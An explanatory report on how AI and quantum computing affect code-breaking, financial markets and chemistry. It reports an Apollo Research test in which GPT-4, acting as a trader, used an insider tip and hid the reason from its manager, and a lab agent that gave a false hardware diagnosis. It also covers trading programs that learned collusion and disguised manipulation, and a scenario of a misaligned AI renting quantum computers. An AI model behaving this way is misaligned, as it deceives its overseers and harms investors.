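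Language models can also do some of a laboratory scientist's work. Acampora and colleagues describe agents that calibrated a superconducting processor for hours without help, then prepared and characterised entangled states about as well as human scientists. They also describe an agent working with a neutral-atom machine that chose an unsuitable measurement in one experiment and gave a plausible but false diagnosis of the hardware in another. Only expert reviewers caught the mistakes. Agents save time on routine work, but a laboratory that trusted them completely could spend weeks looking for a fault that didn't exist.

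### New codes, algorithms and proofs

AI can also search for better error-correcting codes. In 2025, Austin He and Zi-Wen Liu used reinforcement learning to find codes in which each check involves only a few qubits, which makes the checks easier to perform and means they introduce fewer errors. For codes with at most six qubits per check, they reported using 10 to 100 times fewer physical qubits than earlier methods of simplifying checks. This gain is large but theoretical. Engineers would still need to connect the right qubits, decode the errors quickly and operate on the encoded data.

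New quantum algorithms are harder to find than codes, because there is no general test for whether a problem has a fast quantum solution. Acampora and colleagues set a modest goal for the next three to five years, which is to get AI to rediscover known algorithms such as Grover's search. That goal may be too cautious, because AI has advanced quickly in the underlying mathematics. In 2025, GPT-5 suggested a key step that helped Scott Aaronson and Freek Witteveen prove a limit on how reliable certain quantum checks of a proof can become. A year later, an AI model helped prove the whole Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

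Both theorems set limits on what quantum computers can do, so neither makes them more dangerous. AI could just as easily discover a classical algorithm that removes a supposed quantum advantage, so its progress in mathematics could make some quantum threats less likely and others arrive sooner.

### Does AI bring code-breaking machines closer?

Acampora and colleagues write that "AI shortens the path to quantum cryptanalysis" through compilation, error correction and calibration. They are almost certainly right about the direction of the effect, because a code-breaking machine needs fast decoding and stable qubits, and AI has improved both in experiments.

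The review does not estimate how much time AI saves. A percentage improvement in decoding doesn't translate directly into months saved, since a company may be waiting for better materials, lasers or refrigerators. Andrew Briggs, the corresponding author, also has some professional interest in the subject, as he is affiliated with QuantrolOx, which develops software for tuning qubits. However, published results may understate AI's contribution. The review ranks chip design and manufacturing among AI's significant uses, but says companies rarely publish details because the work is close to their trade secrets.

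AI probably accounts for little of the fall in qubit estimates, so the fall is weak evidence that AI has had a large effect so far. The main ideas that cut the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 from 20 million qubits to 900,000 came from human researchers in 2023 and 2024, when AI models could contribute little to such work.

It is harder to judge how much AI contributed to the even lower estimates of 2026. Many researchers now use AI to write code and check calculations, so it may well have helped. But the largest reductions come from assuming different hardware.

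AI is well suited to optimising quantum circuits, because a computer can count a circuit's gates and often check that a shorter version does the same job. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in widely used cryptography might also find much smaller circuits for Shor's algorithm. Forecasts based on the pace of human research could then underestimate progress, though a quantum computer able to run those circuits would still have to be built.

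### Faster migration or slower research?

Acampora and colleagues recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography urgently instead of slowing research. They argue mainly that the same decoders, compilers and calibration tools serve every use of a quantum computer, so slowing their development would also delay work in chemistry and materials. But they also ask for regulated access to quantum hardware, human review of what AI agents do with it, and a statement in each research paper of which capabilities it advances.

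The December disclosures strengthen the case for migration, because replacing the old encryption also protects against attacks that need no quantum computer. Slowing quantum research would not prevent those attacks. Governments also want the research to go faster. According to SIPRI's *Emerging risks at the interface of artificial intelligence and quantum computing* (2026), the European Commission's draft Quantum Act lists AI-based calibration and error correction among its research priorities, while noting that advanced AI could endanger post-quantum cryptography.

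Migration also has risks. Soghoian warns that a rushed change could take important systems out of service, and Schneier was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are still relatively new. Migration also can't protect messages that an adversary has already stored. Every year before an attack becomes practical keeps those messages secret for longer, which is an argument for delaying practical attacks.

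AI companies can restrict the most dangerous work without slowing everything else. On 30 November *The Information*, quoted by int08h, reported that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. Five days later, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement defending tests of their models' code-breaking abilities, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They are also restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks. OpenAI's instruction to staff is compatible with this testing if a small, secure team does it. But secrecy only delays rediscovery, and neither company can control what other laboratories find, so the delay is useful mainly if organisations use it to replace their encryption.

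## Trading and market manipulation

Market manipulation means trading or spreading information to create a false price or a false impression of supply and demand. Making money by forecasting better than other traders is legal, and it usually makes prices more accurate. A quantum computer that only improved forecasts would make its owner richer without increasing manipulation. Quantum computing would be more dangerous if it made manipulation easier or harder to detect.

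Manipulation can take very little computing. In 2011 the US futures trader Michael Coscia used a program that placed a small order to buy at slightly below the market price, then much larger orders to sell. Other traders saw the large orders, expected the price to fall, and sold to Coscia cheaply. The program cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second, then did the same in reverse to sell at a higher price. Coscia made about $1.4 million in under three months. In 2015 a jury convicted him of this practice, called spoofing, in the first criminal trial under the US law against it.

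A manipulator may need up to five things, and a quantum computer would help with few of them.

| Need | Example | Would a quantum computer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Knowing a company's results before they are public | Slightly, by valuing complicated contracts; much more, by breaking encryption |
| Speed | Cancelling a false order before anyone accepts it | No, it is far too slow |
| Capital | Buying enough shares to move the price | Only by breaking into other people's accounts |
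| Coordination | Several traders holding back together | No known advantage |
| Concealment | Making false orders look like normal trading | No known advantage, apart from using stolen accounts |

Code-breaking is the most useful capability listed here, but ordinary hacking already provides much of the same access. In 2015 US authorities charged a group with stealing company announcements from newswire services before publication and making more than $100 million by trading on them. In the first half of 2025, criminals in Japan used stolen login details to place more than ¥500 billion of unauthorised trades through victims' brokerage accounts, apparently to push up the prices of shares they already owned. A quantum computer could open some accounts and messages that resist such methods, but it would have to work quickly because market information soon goes out of date. If a machine took ten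 days to break a key, it would reveal company results due the next day nine days after their publication. The 20-minute attack that Google's researchers describe would be fast enough.

### How amplitude estimation prices a derivative

The other way to gain information is to calculate it. A derivative is a contract whose payoff depends on the price of something else, such as a share or a currency. To value one, a bank works out the average payoff over all the ways that price might move. For complicated contracts it uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates random price paths, calculates the payoff on each and takes the average. The error falls only with the square root of the number of paths, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many paths.

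Amplitude estimation, a quantum algorithm related to Grover's search, needs only ten times as much work to make an estimate ten times as accurate. Suppose the payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and call the average payoff *a*.

1. Put a register of qubits into a superposition of price paths, in which the squared amplitude of each path is its probability.
2. Calculate the payoff on each path, and rotate an extra qubit so that it would give 1 with a probability equal to that payoff. Over all the paths together, the chance of measuring 1 is now *a*.
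3. Apply *k* rounds like those in Grover's search. Each round flips the sign of the part of the state in which the extra qubit is 1, then reflects the whole state about the one from step 2.
4. Measure the extra qubit. Repeat with different values of *k*, and work out *a* from the results.

Measuring straight after step 2 would give one 0 or 1 per run, which is no better than Monte Carlo. The rounds help because they magnify small differences. If *a* = sin²θ, the chance of measuring 1 after *k* rounds is sin²((2*k*+1)θ), the same formula as for search. Without any rounds, the bank would need hundreds of thousands of runs to tell whether *a* is 0.250 or 0.251. After 300 rounds, the angle is 601 times as large, and the chance of measuring 1 is 25% if *a* is 0.250 and 88% if it is 0.251, so a handful of runs is enough. The bank needs the other values of *k* because many different prices would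 give the same percentage after 300 rounds.

Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε uses of the path calculation instead of 1/ε². For a contract that pays at most $10 million, an error of $10,000 (ε = 0.001) takes about 1,000 uses instead of 1,000,000.

This speed-up is quadratic, so slow hardware can cancel it out. Suppose each path takes 10,000 operations. Monte Carlo then needs 10¹⁰ operations, which an H100 GPU running at a hundredth of its full rate can perform in a millisecond. Amplitude estimation needs only 10⁷, but a quantum computer performing 5,700 operations a second would take half an hour. If ε were a thousand times smaller, the GPU would need 17 minutes and the quantum computer 20 days. The bank can also split Monte Carlo paths among any number of processors, while the rounds of amplitude estimation have to run one after another.

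### The hardware that pricing needs

In *A Threshold for Quantum Advantage in Derivative Pricing* (2021), Chakrabarti, Krishnakumar and colleagues, mostly from Goldman Sachs and IBM, made the first complete estimate of the quantum computing resources needed to price contracts that banks really trade. The calculation needed 8,000 logical qubits and 54 million successive layers of T gates, and they estimated that it would have to finish in about a second to beat existing computers. In *Derivative Pricing using Quantum Signal Processing* (2024), Stamatopoulos and Zeng found a simpler way to encode the payoffs, which reduced the requirement to 4,700 logical qubits and a billion T gates, performed at 45 million a second.

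That rate is about 8,000 times the 5,700 operations a second assumed above, and IBM's planned Starling would have only 200 logical qubits. Pricing derivatives also needs more than three times as many logical qubits as Gidney's method for breaking RSA-2048, so quantum computers would probably be able to break banks' encryption before they could value derivatives better than banks do.

*Quantum Computing Applications in Financial Services* (Markham and Grassie, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), draws on interviews with banks, academics and quantum companies. Markham and Grassie expect small tests of amplitude estimation to become feasible within a few years, but write that the method is starting to look like a "false dawn". Banks already get accurate prices in an acceptable time, so it is unclear whether the method's quadratic speed-up would be worth paying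 for.

Better pricing would also do little for a manipulator. A trader who finds an undervalued contract will buy it, which moves the price towards its correct level. Derivatives can give somebody a reason to manipulate, but if a contract pays out only when a share closes above $100, its holder can see without a quantum computer that they would gain by pushing the price from $99.90 to $100.10.

### Choosing a portfolio and predicting prices

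Portfolio optimisation means choosing how much of each asset to hold. In the standard version, an investor picks a list of weights *w* that maximises

μ·*w* − λ*w*ᵀΣ*w*,

where μ lists the expected returns, Σ describes how the returns vary together, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Ordinary computers solve this quickly even for thousands of assets. It becomes hard when the investor adds conditions such as holding exactly 50 out of 500 shares, which can be done in about 10⁶⁹ ways. Quantum optimisers can take on such problems, but the general methods again give at most a quadratic gain.

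A problem with a huge number of combinations can look harder than it is. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, repeats a technology firm's calculation in *Potential Applications of Quantum Computing in the Securities Industry* that 5,000 trades can be put in more than 4.2 × 10^16,325 different orders. The report adds that firms hope a quantum computer could survey many solutions at once. But 5,000 numbers can be arranged in just as many ways, and a laptop sorts them in about a millisecond because it doesn't try every arrangement. Searching every arrangement would be hopeless even for a quantum computer, because Grover's search algorithm would need more than 10^8,162 tests.

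Even a perfect optimiser relies on uncertain forecasts. Suppose a share's annual return typically varies by 20 percentage points around its average. Estimating that average with a standard error of 2 points takes (20/2)² = 100 years of data, however fast the computer is. Prices are also hard to predict because other traders are looking for the same patterns. Once enough of them find one, their trades change the price until the pattern disappears.

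There is little reason to expect quantum machine learning to find patterns that other methods miss, though it still might. Markham and Grassie describe the work in finance as exploratory, with no set of algorithms that have known speed-ups. ESMA's *Quantum computing in financial markets* (2026), a presentation by the European Union's securities regulator, says some methods might offer exponential speed-ups but calls their feasibility uncertain.

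### The HSBC and IBM bond-trading trial

In September 2025 the bank HSBC (2025) announced the "world's first-known empirical evidence" that current quantum computers might be valuable in bond trading. Working with IBM, it had become up to 34% better at predicting whether customers would accept its prices.

A customer who wants to trade a corporate bond usually asks several dealers for a price, and each dealer answers without seeing the others' quotes. A dealer who knows how likely the customer is to accept can choose a better price. Ciceri, Cottrell and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced fill probability estimates in institutional algorithmic bond trading*, describe how they tried to predict this:

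1. They took 143,912 requests from 69 trading days in 2024 and picked a random sample of 16,000. Each request came with 216 numbers describing it and the state of the market.
2. They used these numbers as rotation angles in a circuit on 109 qubits of an IBM processor. Measuring every qubit in three different ways, with 4,096 runs for each average, turned the 216 numbers into 327 new ones.
3. They trained four common types of machine-learning model to predict acceptance, using either the original numbers or the new ones, and tested them on later requests.
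4. They repeated the test with new numbers from a classical simulation of the same circuit, without hardware noise.

Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen accepted quote above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Numbers given to the models | Score within a day of the training data | Score one trading day later |
|---|---|---|
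| Original | about 0.63 | about 0.63 |
| Noiseless simulation | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Quantum hardware, shorter circuit | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Quantum hardware, longer circuit | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The 34% is the difference between 0.97 and 0.63. It does not mean that HSBC won a third more trades or predicted a third more outcomes correctly. The team tested the models on past data, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if HSBC changed its prices and its rivals responded.

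The gain came entirely from runs on noisy hardware. When a classical computer carried out the intended calculation without errors, the models did slightly worse than with the original numbers. The longer circuit, which accumulates more noise, did much better than the shorter one. The team also removed the operations that link pairs of qubits, left the qubits idle for the same length of time, and got comparable results. Without those links, a classical computer can simulate each qubit separately, so a quantum speed-up can't explain the gain.

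A more likely explanation is that information about the outcomes leaked into the data. A quantum processor's noise drifts over time. If accepted requests had mostly run in the morning and rejected ones in the afternoon, a model could have learned to tell them apart by the noise. Ciceri and colleagues found a slight drift when they ran identical inputs repeatedly, and they acknowledge that the processing order might have left traces in the data. They call the size of the gain questionable and say they cannot explain it.

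Two of the team's checks are evidence against a simple leak, though neither rules one out. The result was almost the same on two other IBM processors, but a leak caused by the order of processing would reappear if that order stayed the same. The team then tested the models on requests that had never been through the quantum computer, giving each one the new numbers of a closely matching request from the sample. The best score was 0.89. But those numbers included the matching request's noise, so a leak could persist if similar requests tended to have the same outcome. A score of 0.97 is also implausibly high for an event that depends on rival quotes the dealer can't see.

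Scott Aaronson responded on the day of the announcement with *HSBC unleashes yet another “qombie”*, his word for a zombie claim of quantum advantage. He argued that a benefit that depends on noise is probably an artefact of which methods the team compared. He also suspected selection bias, since nobody knows how many similar trials failed and went unpublished. In his view, researchers should show a real quantum computational advantage on some test problem, even a useless one, before they look for profits.

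One of Aaronson's readers objected that useful noise is still useful, even without a speed-up. That is fair in principle, because random noise can help a model learn and a bank needn't care where its profit comes from. Aaronson replied that, in that case, a systematic search would have found the same benefit in noise from other sources, such as sunspots. The team did try simulated noise, which didn't reproduce the gain. IBM still wrote that the results showed the potential for "a substantial competitive advantage", but they are better evidence of an unexplained fault in the experiment.

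### Quantum computers and high-frequency trading

High-frequency traders compete to react first when a price changes. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) studied message records from the London Stock Exchange in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* and found that these races most commonly last 5 to 10 microseconds. An error-corrected quantum computer running at 5,700 operations a second takes 175 microseconds per operation, so a typical race would end well before it completed one.

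Quantum computers without error correction perform operations faster but need many runs to give an accurate average. HSBC's method takes about 12,000 runs per request, or 1.2 seconds if each run lasts a tenth of a millisecond. The team therefore designed the method so that the quantum computer prepares its numbers in advance and an ordinary computer looks up the closest match when a request arrives. Bond dealers have seconds to answer, so the delay matters less than it would on a stock exchange.

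A quantum computer might also work out a trading strategy overnight for a fast classical program to carry out the next day. This would be an advantage only if the strategy were better than one a classical computer could find in the same night, so the same limits on optimisation and prediction apply.

### Manipulation by ordinary AI

There is much better evidence that ordinary AI could harm markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which trading programs had private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error which trades made the most money. The programs came to collude, earning more than they would have under competition, although they never communicated and nobody had told them to cooperate.

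To see why holding back pays, suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110. If both buy heavily, the price might jump to $108 and leave them a profit of $2 a share. If both buy gently, it might rise only to $103, for a profit of $7. Each is tempted to buy more than the other, so the restraint needs something to sustain it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two mechanisms:

- **Punishment.** The programs traded gently until the price moved more than expected, which suggested that one of them had broken ranks. They then all traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits and made breaking ranks unattractive.
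- **A shared learning error.** A program that happened to lose money on an aggressive trade, through bad luck, rated such trades as poor and stopped trying them. Because all the programs learned in the same flawed way, they all became too cautious.

This hurts other investors, who sell an asset worth $110 for $103, and it makes the price a less accurate guide to the asset's value. It is also hard to address legally, because collusion cases normally depend on an agreement. The experiment used simple learning programs in an artificial market, so it doesn't show how often this happens on real exchanges. But the second mechanism is worrying because it needs hardly any intelligence. More computing power might even weaken it by letting the programs explore more options.

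Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has warned that a program told only to make money could learn by itself to manipulate prices. He told the US Senate's banking committee in 2023 that laws based on human intent may not cover such a case. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023), Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman studied a simulated trading program that also held contracts tied to an average market price. Trained to maximise its total profit, the program gave up money on its trades to move that average and gained more than that on the contracts.

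In 2020, Wellman and Xintong Wang trained a program to disguise manipulative orders as those of a market maker, a trader who continually offers to buy and sell. A second program tried to tell the disguised orders from real ones, and each program improved by competing with the other. Regulators could use the disguised orders to train better detectors, but a manipulator could use the same technique to avoid being caught.

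Language models can break trading rules as well. In a 2023 test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, GPT-4 played a trader under pressure to make money. It often traded on an insider's tip and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. GPT-4 is an old model, so the test is poor evidence about how often current models would do this, but it shows that a model can conceal what it has done without being told to.

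Actual cases have involved cruder programs. In 2014 the trading firm Athena Capital Research paid a $1 million penalty to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC, the firm had used an algorithm to flood the market with orders in the last two seconds of the trading day to push closing prices in its favour. As in Coscia's case, people had designed the manipulation and the program carried it out. Proving intent would be harder if the program had discovered the method itself.

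### What regulators and exchanges expect

Regulators and exchanges have written far more about quantum code-breaking than about quantum trading. ESMA calls breaking current encryption the "single most significant risk" from capable quantum computers. The G7 (2026) also puts data security first and describes many financial applications of quantum computing as exploratory.

Exchanges are less worried. *Regulatory Signals and Industry Perspectives on Quantum Computing Preparedness*, published by the World Federation of Exchanges in January 2026, describes a preliminary survey of the federation's members. They considered the risks from generative AI "far more urgent and immediate", and most expected a quantum computer capable of breaking encryption to be at least five to ten years away. The federation argued that some regulatory pressure might be premature. The members' estimate for quantum computers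 was reasonable, but in December US agencies warned of AI discoveries affecting some current cryptography and urged a faster move to new encryption. Exchanges that had put off listing where they use encryption then had less time than they expected to make the change.

FINRA's *Regulatory Considerations for Quantum Computing* advises brokers to consider how algorithms run on a quantum computer might affect the stability of the firm or the market. It also refers to earlier advice to have a committee from several disciplines review algorithmic trading. FINRA thinks quantum computing could worsen two known problems with AI, biased data and decisions that nobody can explain.

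Markham and Grassie come closest to addressing manipulation. They held a workshop in which FCA staff discussed future trading scenarios without being told that these involved quantum computing. The participants worried that firms with early access might gain a "short-lived but significant advantage", as high-frequency traders once did, and wanted market surveillance to keep up. They also saw a risk that many firms would depend on the same few suppliers. Markham and Grassie expect no need for new regulations in the near term, which makes sense for manipulation, because a false order has the same effect whatever kind of computer is used to generate it.

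### "Quantum AI" investment platforms

Some harm does not require a quantum computer. In May 2024 Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission warned the public about a cryptocurrency platform called Quantum AI, which claimed to trade with artificial intelligence. The regulator suspected it of using deepfake videos and photos of Elon Musk to present him as the developer of its technology.

Platforms of this type typically advertise steady profits from a small first deposit, often around $250. The customer then sees a convincing display of rising gains, usually based on invented trades, and a friendly "account manager" suggests paying in more. When the customer tries to withdraw the money, the platform demands taxes or fees, or stops answering.

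The word "quantum" is useful in this fraud because few customers can judge the claim. People at an FCA event warned of "fake claims" of quantum capability, according to an older article by the regulator. Regulated firms exaggerate too. In March 2024, two US investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false statements about their use of AI. A customer can safely ignore any offer of guaranteed profits from quantum trading, since even HSBC's best result came from a test on old data and has not been explained.

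### Prices moved by news, and bitcoin's fall in December 2026

News about quantum computing can also move prices, whether or not it is sound. IBM's shares rose 5% on the day of the HSBC announcement, as Nolan (2025) reported in *HSBC claims a quantum computing breakthrough in bond trading*. The rise added more than $10 billion to its market value. Global Trading's *Experts pour cold water on HSBC quantum computing ‘breakthrough’* reported the same rise alongside Aaronson's objections. Four US-listed quantum companies were together worth more than $65 billion at their peak and $45 billion in late May 2026, according to ESMA.

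Bitcoin's price reacted much more strongly to the US government's warning of 2 December 2026 about AI discoveries in cryptography. Owners spend bitcoins with 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures, so anyone who could forge these could take other people's coins. The table combines figures from several news reports. The prices for 4 November and just before the fall are estimates based on the percentage changes in those reports.

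| Date | Price of one bitcoin |
|---|---|
| October 2025 (record) | above $126,000 |
| 4 November 2026 | about $82,000 |
| Just before the fall of 3 December | about $59,000 |
| 3 December, lowest point | $50,926 |
| 3 December, later | $54,265 |
| 5 December | below $41,000 |

The warning clearly contributed to the fall. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed the selling on 3 December "in significant part" to fears about cryptographic security. But on these figures, more than half of the fall since early November came before the warning. Bitcoin was already falling after a $6.3 billion breach of the exchange Binance, according to The National's *Bitcoin hits 34-month low after AI encryption call* (2026). The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reports that investors were also watching interest rates.

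Borrowing probably made the fall steeper. A trader who puts down $10,000 and borrows $90,000 to buy $100,000 of bitcoin loses the entire $10,000 if the price falls 10%. The exchange then automatically sells the bitcoin to recover the loan, which pushes the price down further and may force the next trader out. Forced sales across all cryptocurrencies came to more than $2.2 billion in 24 hours, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026).

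Bitcoin is also harder to repair than a bank's systems. A bank can order its staff to replace the encryption, but bitcoin has no central owner, so its users have to agree on a new signature method and then move their coins to it. Inquisitr reported in *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) that Standard Chartered halved its 2027 bitcoin forecast to $100,000 because of this problem.

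The Binance breach and worries about interest rates are enough to explain why bitcoin fell before the warning, so the price movements are not evidence that anybody traded on advance knowledge of it. Showing that somebody had misused the information would take trading records and proof of what that person knew at the time. AI companies can reduce the risk by banning employees who know about such a discovery from trading, as banks do with staff who know about a planned merger.

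A manipulator could also profit from this kind of fear by betting against bitcoin and then falsely announcing that a quantum computer had broken its signatures. False news has moved the price before. In January 2024, hackers took over the SEC's account on X and announced that it had approved new bitcoin funds. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 when the SEC corrected the post. A court later sentenced one of those involved to 14 months in prison. A false claim of code-breaking would be easier to expose, because anyone who could really break the signatures could prove it by signing a message with somebody else's key. Exchanges and journalists could ask for such a signature, made with the owner's consent, before repeating the claim.

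## Simulating molecules and the risk of weapons

A molecule is a quantum system, so simulating one suits a quantum computer better than trading bonds or training a language model does. Schiffer (2022), in *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, singled out this application as a danger to humanity's survival. His argument assumes that quantum computers will make a large class of currently infeasible calculations feasible, and that the inability to do them now holds back dangerous research.

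### Why molecules are hard to calculate

Electrons in a molecule occupy orbitals, each of which can hold two electrons with opposite spins. The simplest description of the hydrogen molecule has two orbitals and therefore four places for electrons. The molecule's two electrons can occupy these places in six ways, and an exact description gives an amplitude for each. Ten electrons can occupy ten orbitals in 184,756 ways.

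The standard benchmark is FeMoco, the nitrogen-fixing iron–molybdenum cluster mentioned earlier. The more realistic of its two common models has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. The electrons can fill those orbitals in about 3 × 10³⁶ ways, and no computer could store an amplitude for each.

A quantum computer avoids the list by using one qubit for each place. The qubit is 1 if an electron is there and 0 if not, so the larger FeMoco model takes 152 logical qubits, plus others as working space. In digital quantum simulation, a programmable quantum computer uses such qubits to calculate how the electrons behave. The usual goal is the energy of the ground state, the molecule's state of lowest energy:

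1. Prepare a state that resembles the ground state. A chemist normally gets this first guess from a cheaper classical calculation.
2. Let the qubits evolve according to rules that copy the forces between the electrons and the nuclei.
3. Estimate the energy from the rate at which the state's phase turns, using a Fourier transform as in the HHL algorithm. Halving the error takes twice as much evolution.

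Chemists want to know the energies of molecules because differences between them determine which reactions happen and how fast. They usually aim for an error of at most 1 kilocalorie per mole, known as chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold. For FeMoco, 1 kilocalorie per mole is one part in 14 million of the total energy.

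The number of runs needed depends heavily on the first guess at the ground state, called the starting state. Each run returns one of the molecule's possible energies at random, and the chance of getting the lowest equals the ground state's share of the starting state. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) found that a single arrangement of electrons makes up 44.7% of their approximate ground state for FeMoco with one choice of orbitals, and 4.7% with another. Starting from that arrangement, a chemist would need about two runs on average in the first case and 21 in the second. The share can be much smaller for larger molecules. If it is 90% for each of 100 independent parts, it is only 0.003% for the whole. *What is a good use case for quantum computers?* (2025) points out that the method becomes infeasible if nobody can find a good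 enough starting state.

This weakens Schiffer's first assumption, that simulation has an exponential speed-up. The assumption is fair for simulating how a general quantum system changes over time. But for ground-state energies, an exponential speed-up needs molecules for which a classical computer can easily find a good guess but needs exponentially long to improve it. Garnet Chan, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, writes in *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (2026) that nobody has found convincing evidence that chemically relevant problems are like this.

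### What FeMoco would take

Estimates of the hardware needed to simulate FeMoco have fallen quickly. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues, 2026), by a team nearly all at Google, packs logical qubits more tightly. This cuts the team's earlier estimate of 3.2 million physical qubits to as few as 89,000, though the computation would take much longer. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) comes from Alice & Bob and assumes the company's cat qubits.

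| Estimate | Orbitals in the model | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues | 54 | 89,000 | under a month | superconducting, neighbour links only |
| Low and colleagues | 54 | 200,000 | under a day | the same |
| Low and colleagues | 54 | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours | the same |
| Kroell and colleagues | 54 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours | cat qubits, almost no bit flips |
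| Kroell and colleagues | 76 | 7,462 | 3.3 days | the same |
| Koh and colleagues | 76 | 15.7 million | 1.4 days | trapped ions in linked modules |

Kroell and colleagues estimate that the smaller model would need about 12,100 cat qubits under a less demanding assumption about bit flips. Better algorithms have helped even more than better codes. According to *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025), an early method for the smaller model needed 111 logical qubits and about 10¹⁵ T gates, while a recent one needs 1,137 logical qubits but only 340 million T gates. *Neutral atom quantum computing for materials science and quantum chemistry* (2026) forecasts tens to hundreds of logical qubits within a few years, but useful chemistry needs thousands.

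### Ordinary computers solved the benchmark first

Chan's group found the ground state of the 54-orbital model in a few hours on a laptop, because the model happened to leave out the unpaired electrons that make the real cluster difficult. The group then built the 76-orbital model, which includes them.

In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues solved the FeMo-cofactor model too, in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*. The electrons on the cluster's iron atoms can arrange themselves in many competing ways, so the team started with 78,750 guesses. They ranked these with a fast, rough method and passed the best to slower, more accurate ones until three candidates remained. Two very different methods then gave nearly the same energy, with an uncertainty of about 1.25 kilocalories per mole. The most demanding part took 2.8 million core-hours, which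 would ideally take under a minute on the Frontier supercomputer.

Both methods relied on extrapolation, which has no formal error bound. Without extrapolation, the team estimated that the calculation would take 23 hours on Frontier, while an estimate from the previous year gave 8.6 hours for a quantum computer. The lack of an error bound matters because a classical program can appear to have finished when it has settled on the wrong state. Koh and colleagues showed that this had made published energies for one form of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, as much as 20 kilocalories per mole too high. With a good starting state, a quantum computer would give an energy with a known error, which Chan considers one of its real advantages.

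Koh and colleagues also compared costs for seven difficult molecular models. They assumed that a quantum computer with millions of qubits would rent for $7,000 an hour, today's price for a 36-qubit machine. Even with this assumption, which favors the quantum computer, ordinary computers were cheaper for six of the seven models. The result for FeMoco was undecided because its break-even price was between $721 and $12,114 an hour. Size was a poor guide to difficulty. The break-even price was about $170 an hour for an iron–sulphur cluster with 36 orbitals, but 11 cents an hour for a ruthenium catalyst with 100 orbitals.

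In Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026), the theorist James Whitfield objects that twenty years of work on one molecule, FeMoco, may not carry over to others. He expects quantum computers to have an advantage in modelling how molecules change over time. *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (2025) forecasts that classical methods will stay ahead in many cases for at least two decades, but that quantum computers will probably overtake the most accurate classical methods within about ten years for systems of tens or hundreds of atoms. Quantum computing is therefore likely to become useful for chemistry eventually, though more as a gradual improvement than as the sudden opening that Schiffer describes.

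### Neural networks as rivals and partners

Researchers are also using AI models on these problems, as an alternative to quantum computers. One kind of neural network takes an arrangement of electrons and returns its amplitude. Training adjusts the network to make the energy as low as possible, and requires no experimental data. *Spin-adapted neural network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* (2026) describes a network that beat one recent conventional calculation for FeMoco but not the best estimate, by Zhai and colleagues. Researchers combined another network, QiankunNet, with a random-sampling method and ran a FeMoco calculation in 1.75 hours on 1,280 supercomputer nodes.

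Neural networks also improve the results from noisy quantum computers. In *Accelerating Quantum-Classical Auxiliary-Field Quantum Monte Carlo with Shadow-Trained Neural Quantum States* (2026), Provazza, Knitter and colleagues, all at IonQ, trained a neural network on noisy quantum data about a nickel catalyst. It recovered the reaction energies an ideal quantum computer would have given, while the standard method got them badly wrong from the same data. In *Transformer refined quantum sampling for strongly correlated electronic structure* (2026), a quantum processor generated candidates for the important arrangements of electrons in another nitrogenase cluster, and QiankunNet refined them in about 7,200 GPU-hours.

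### Schiffer's argument

Schiffer starts from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which argues that humanity cannot survive for long at its present level of technological risk. Ord estimated a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe in the next century from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) and a one in thirty chance from engineered pandemics. Schiffer gives three ways digital quantum simulation could add to the risk.

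The first risk is general. Simulation would speed up research on chemicals, materials and much else, and this would bring more danger if governments do not learn to control dangerous technologies at the same pace.

The second scenario concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus to find out how it could become more contagious or more lethal. If simulation replaced some of the laboratory work, more groups might do this research. Schiffer calls this scenario hypothetical. He also cites a 2014 paper by Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris on why engineering a pandemic is much harder than non-experts, himself included, sometimes suggest.

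In the third scenario, a misaligned AI rents a quantum computer through the cloud. It could then do research that currently requires people in a laboratory, and use the results to become more capable.

Schiffer also gives arguments against his own view. The same simulations could help researchers find medicines and vaccines, and catalysts that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They might make gain-of-function research safer, since a simulated virus can't escape. Halting technology would also leave humanity exposed to natural threats such as asteroids. Schiffer replies that humanity can't recover from extinction, so the risk of it should count for much more than ordinary benefits, and that society can restrict one field without halting the others. He calls for research on how to control the risk and would still allow responsible uses.

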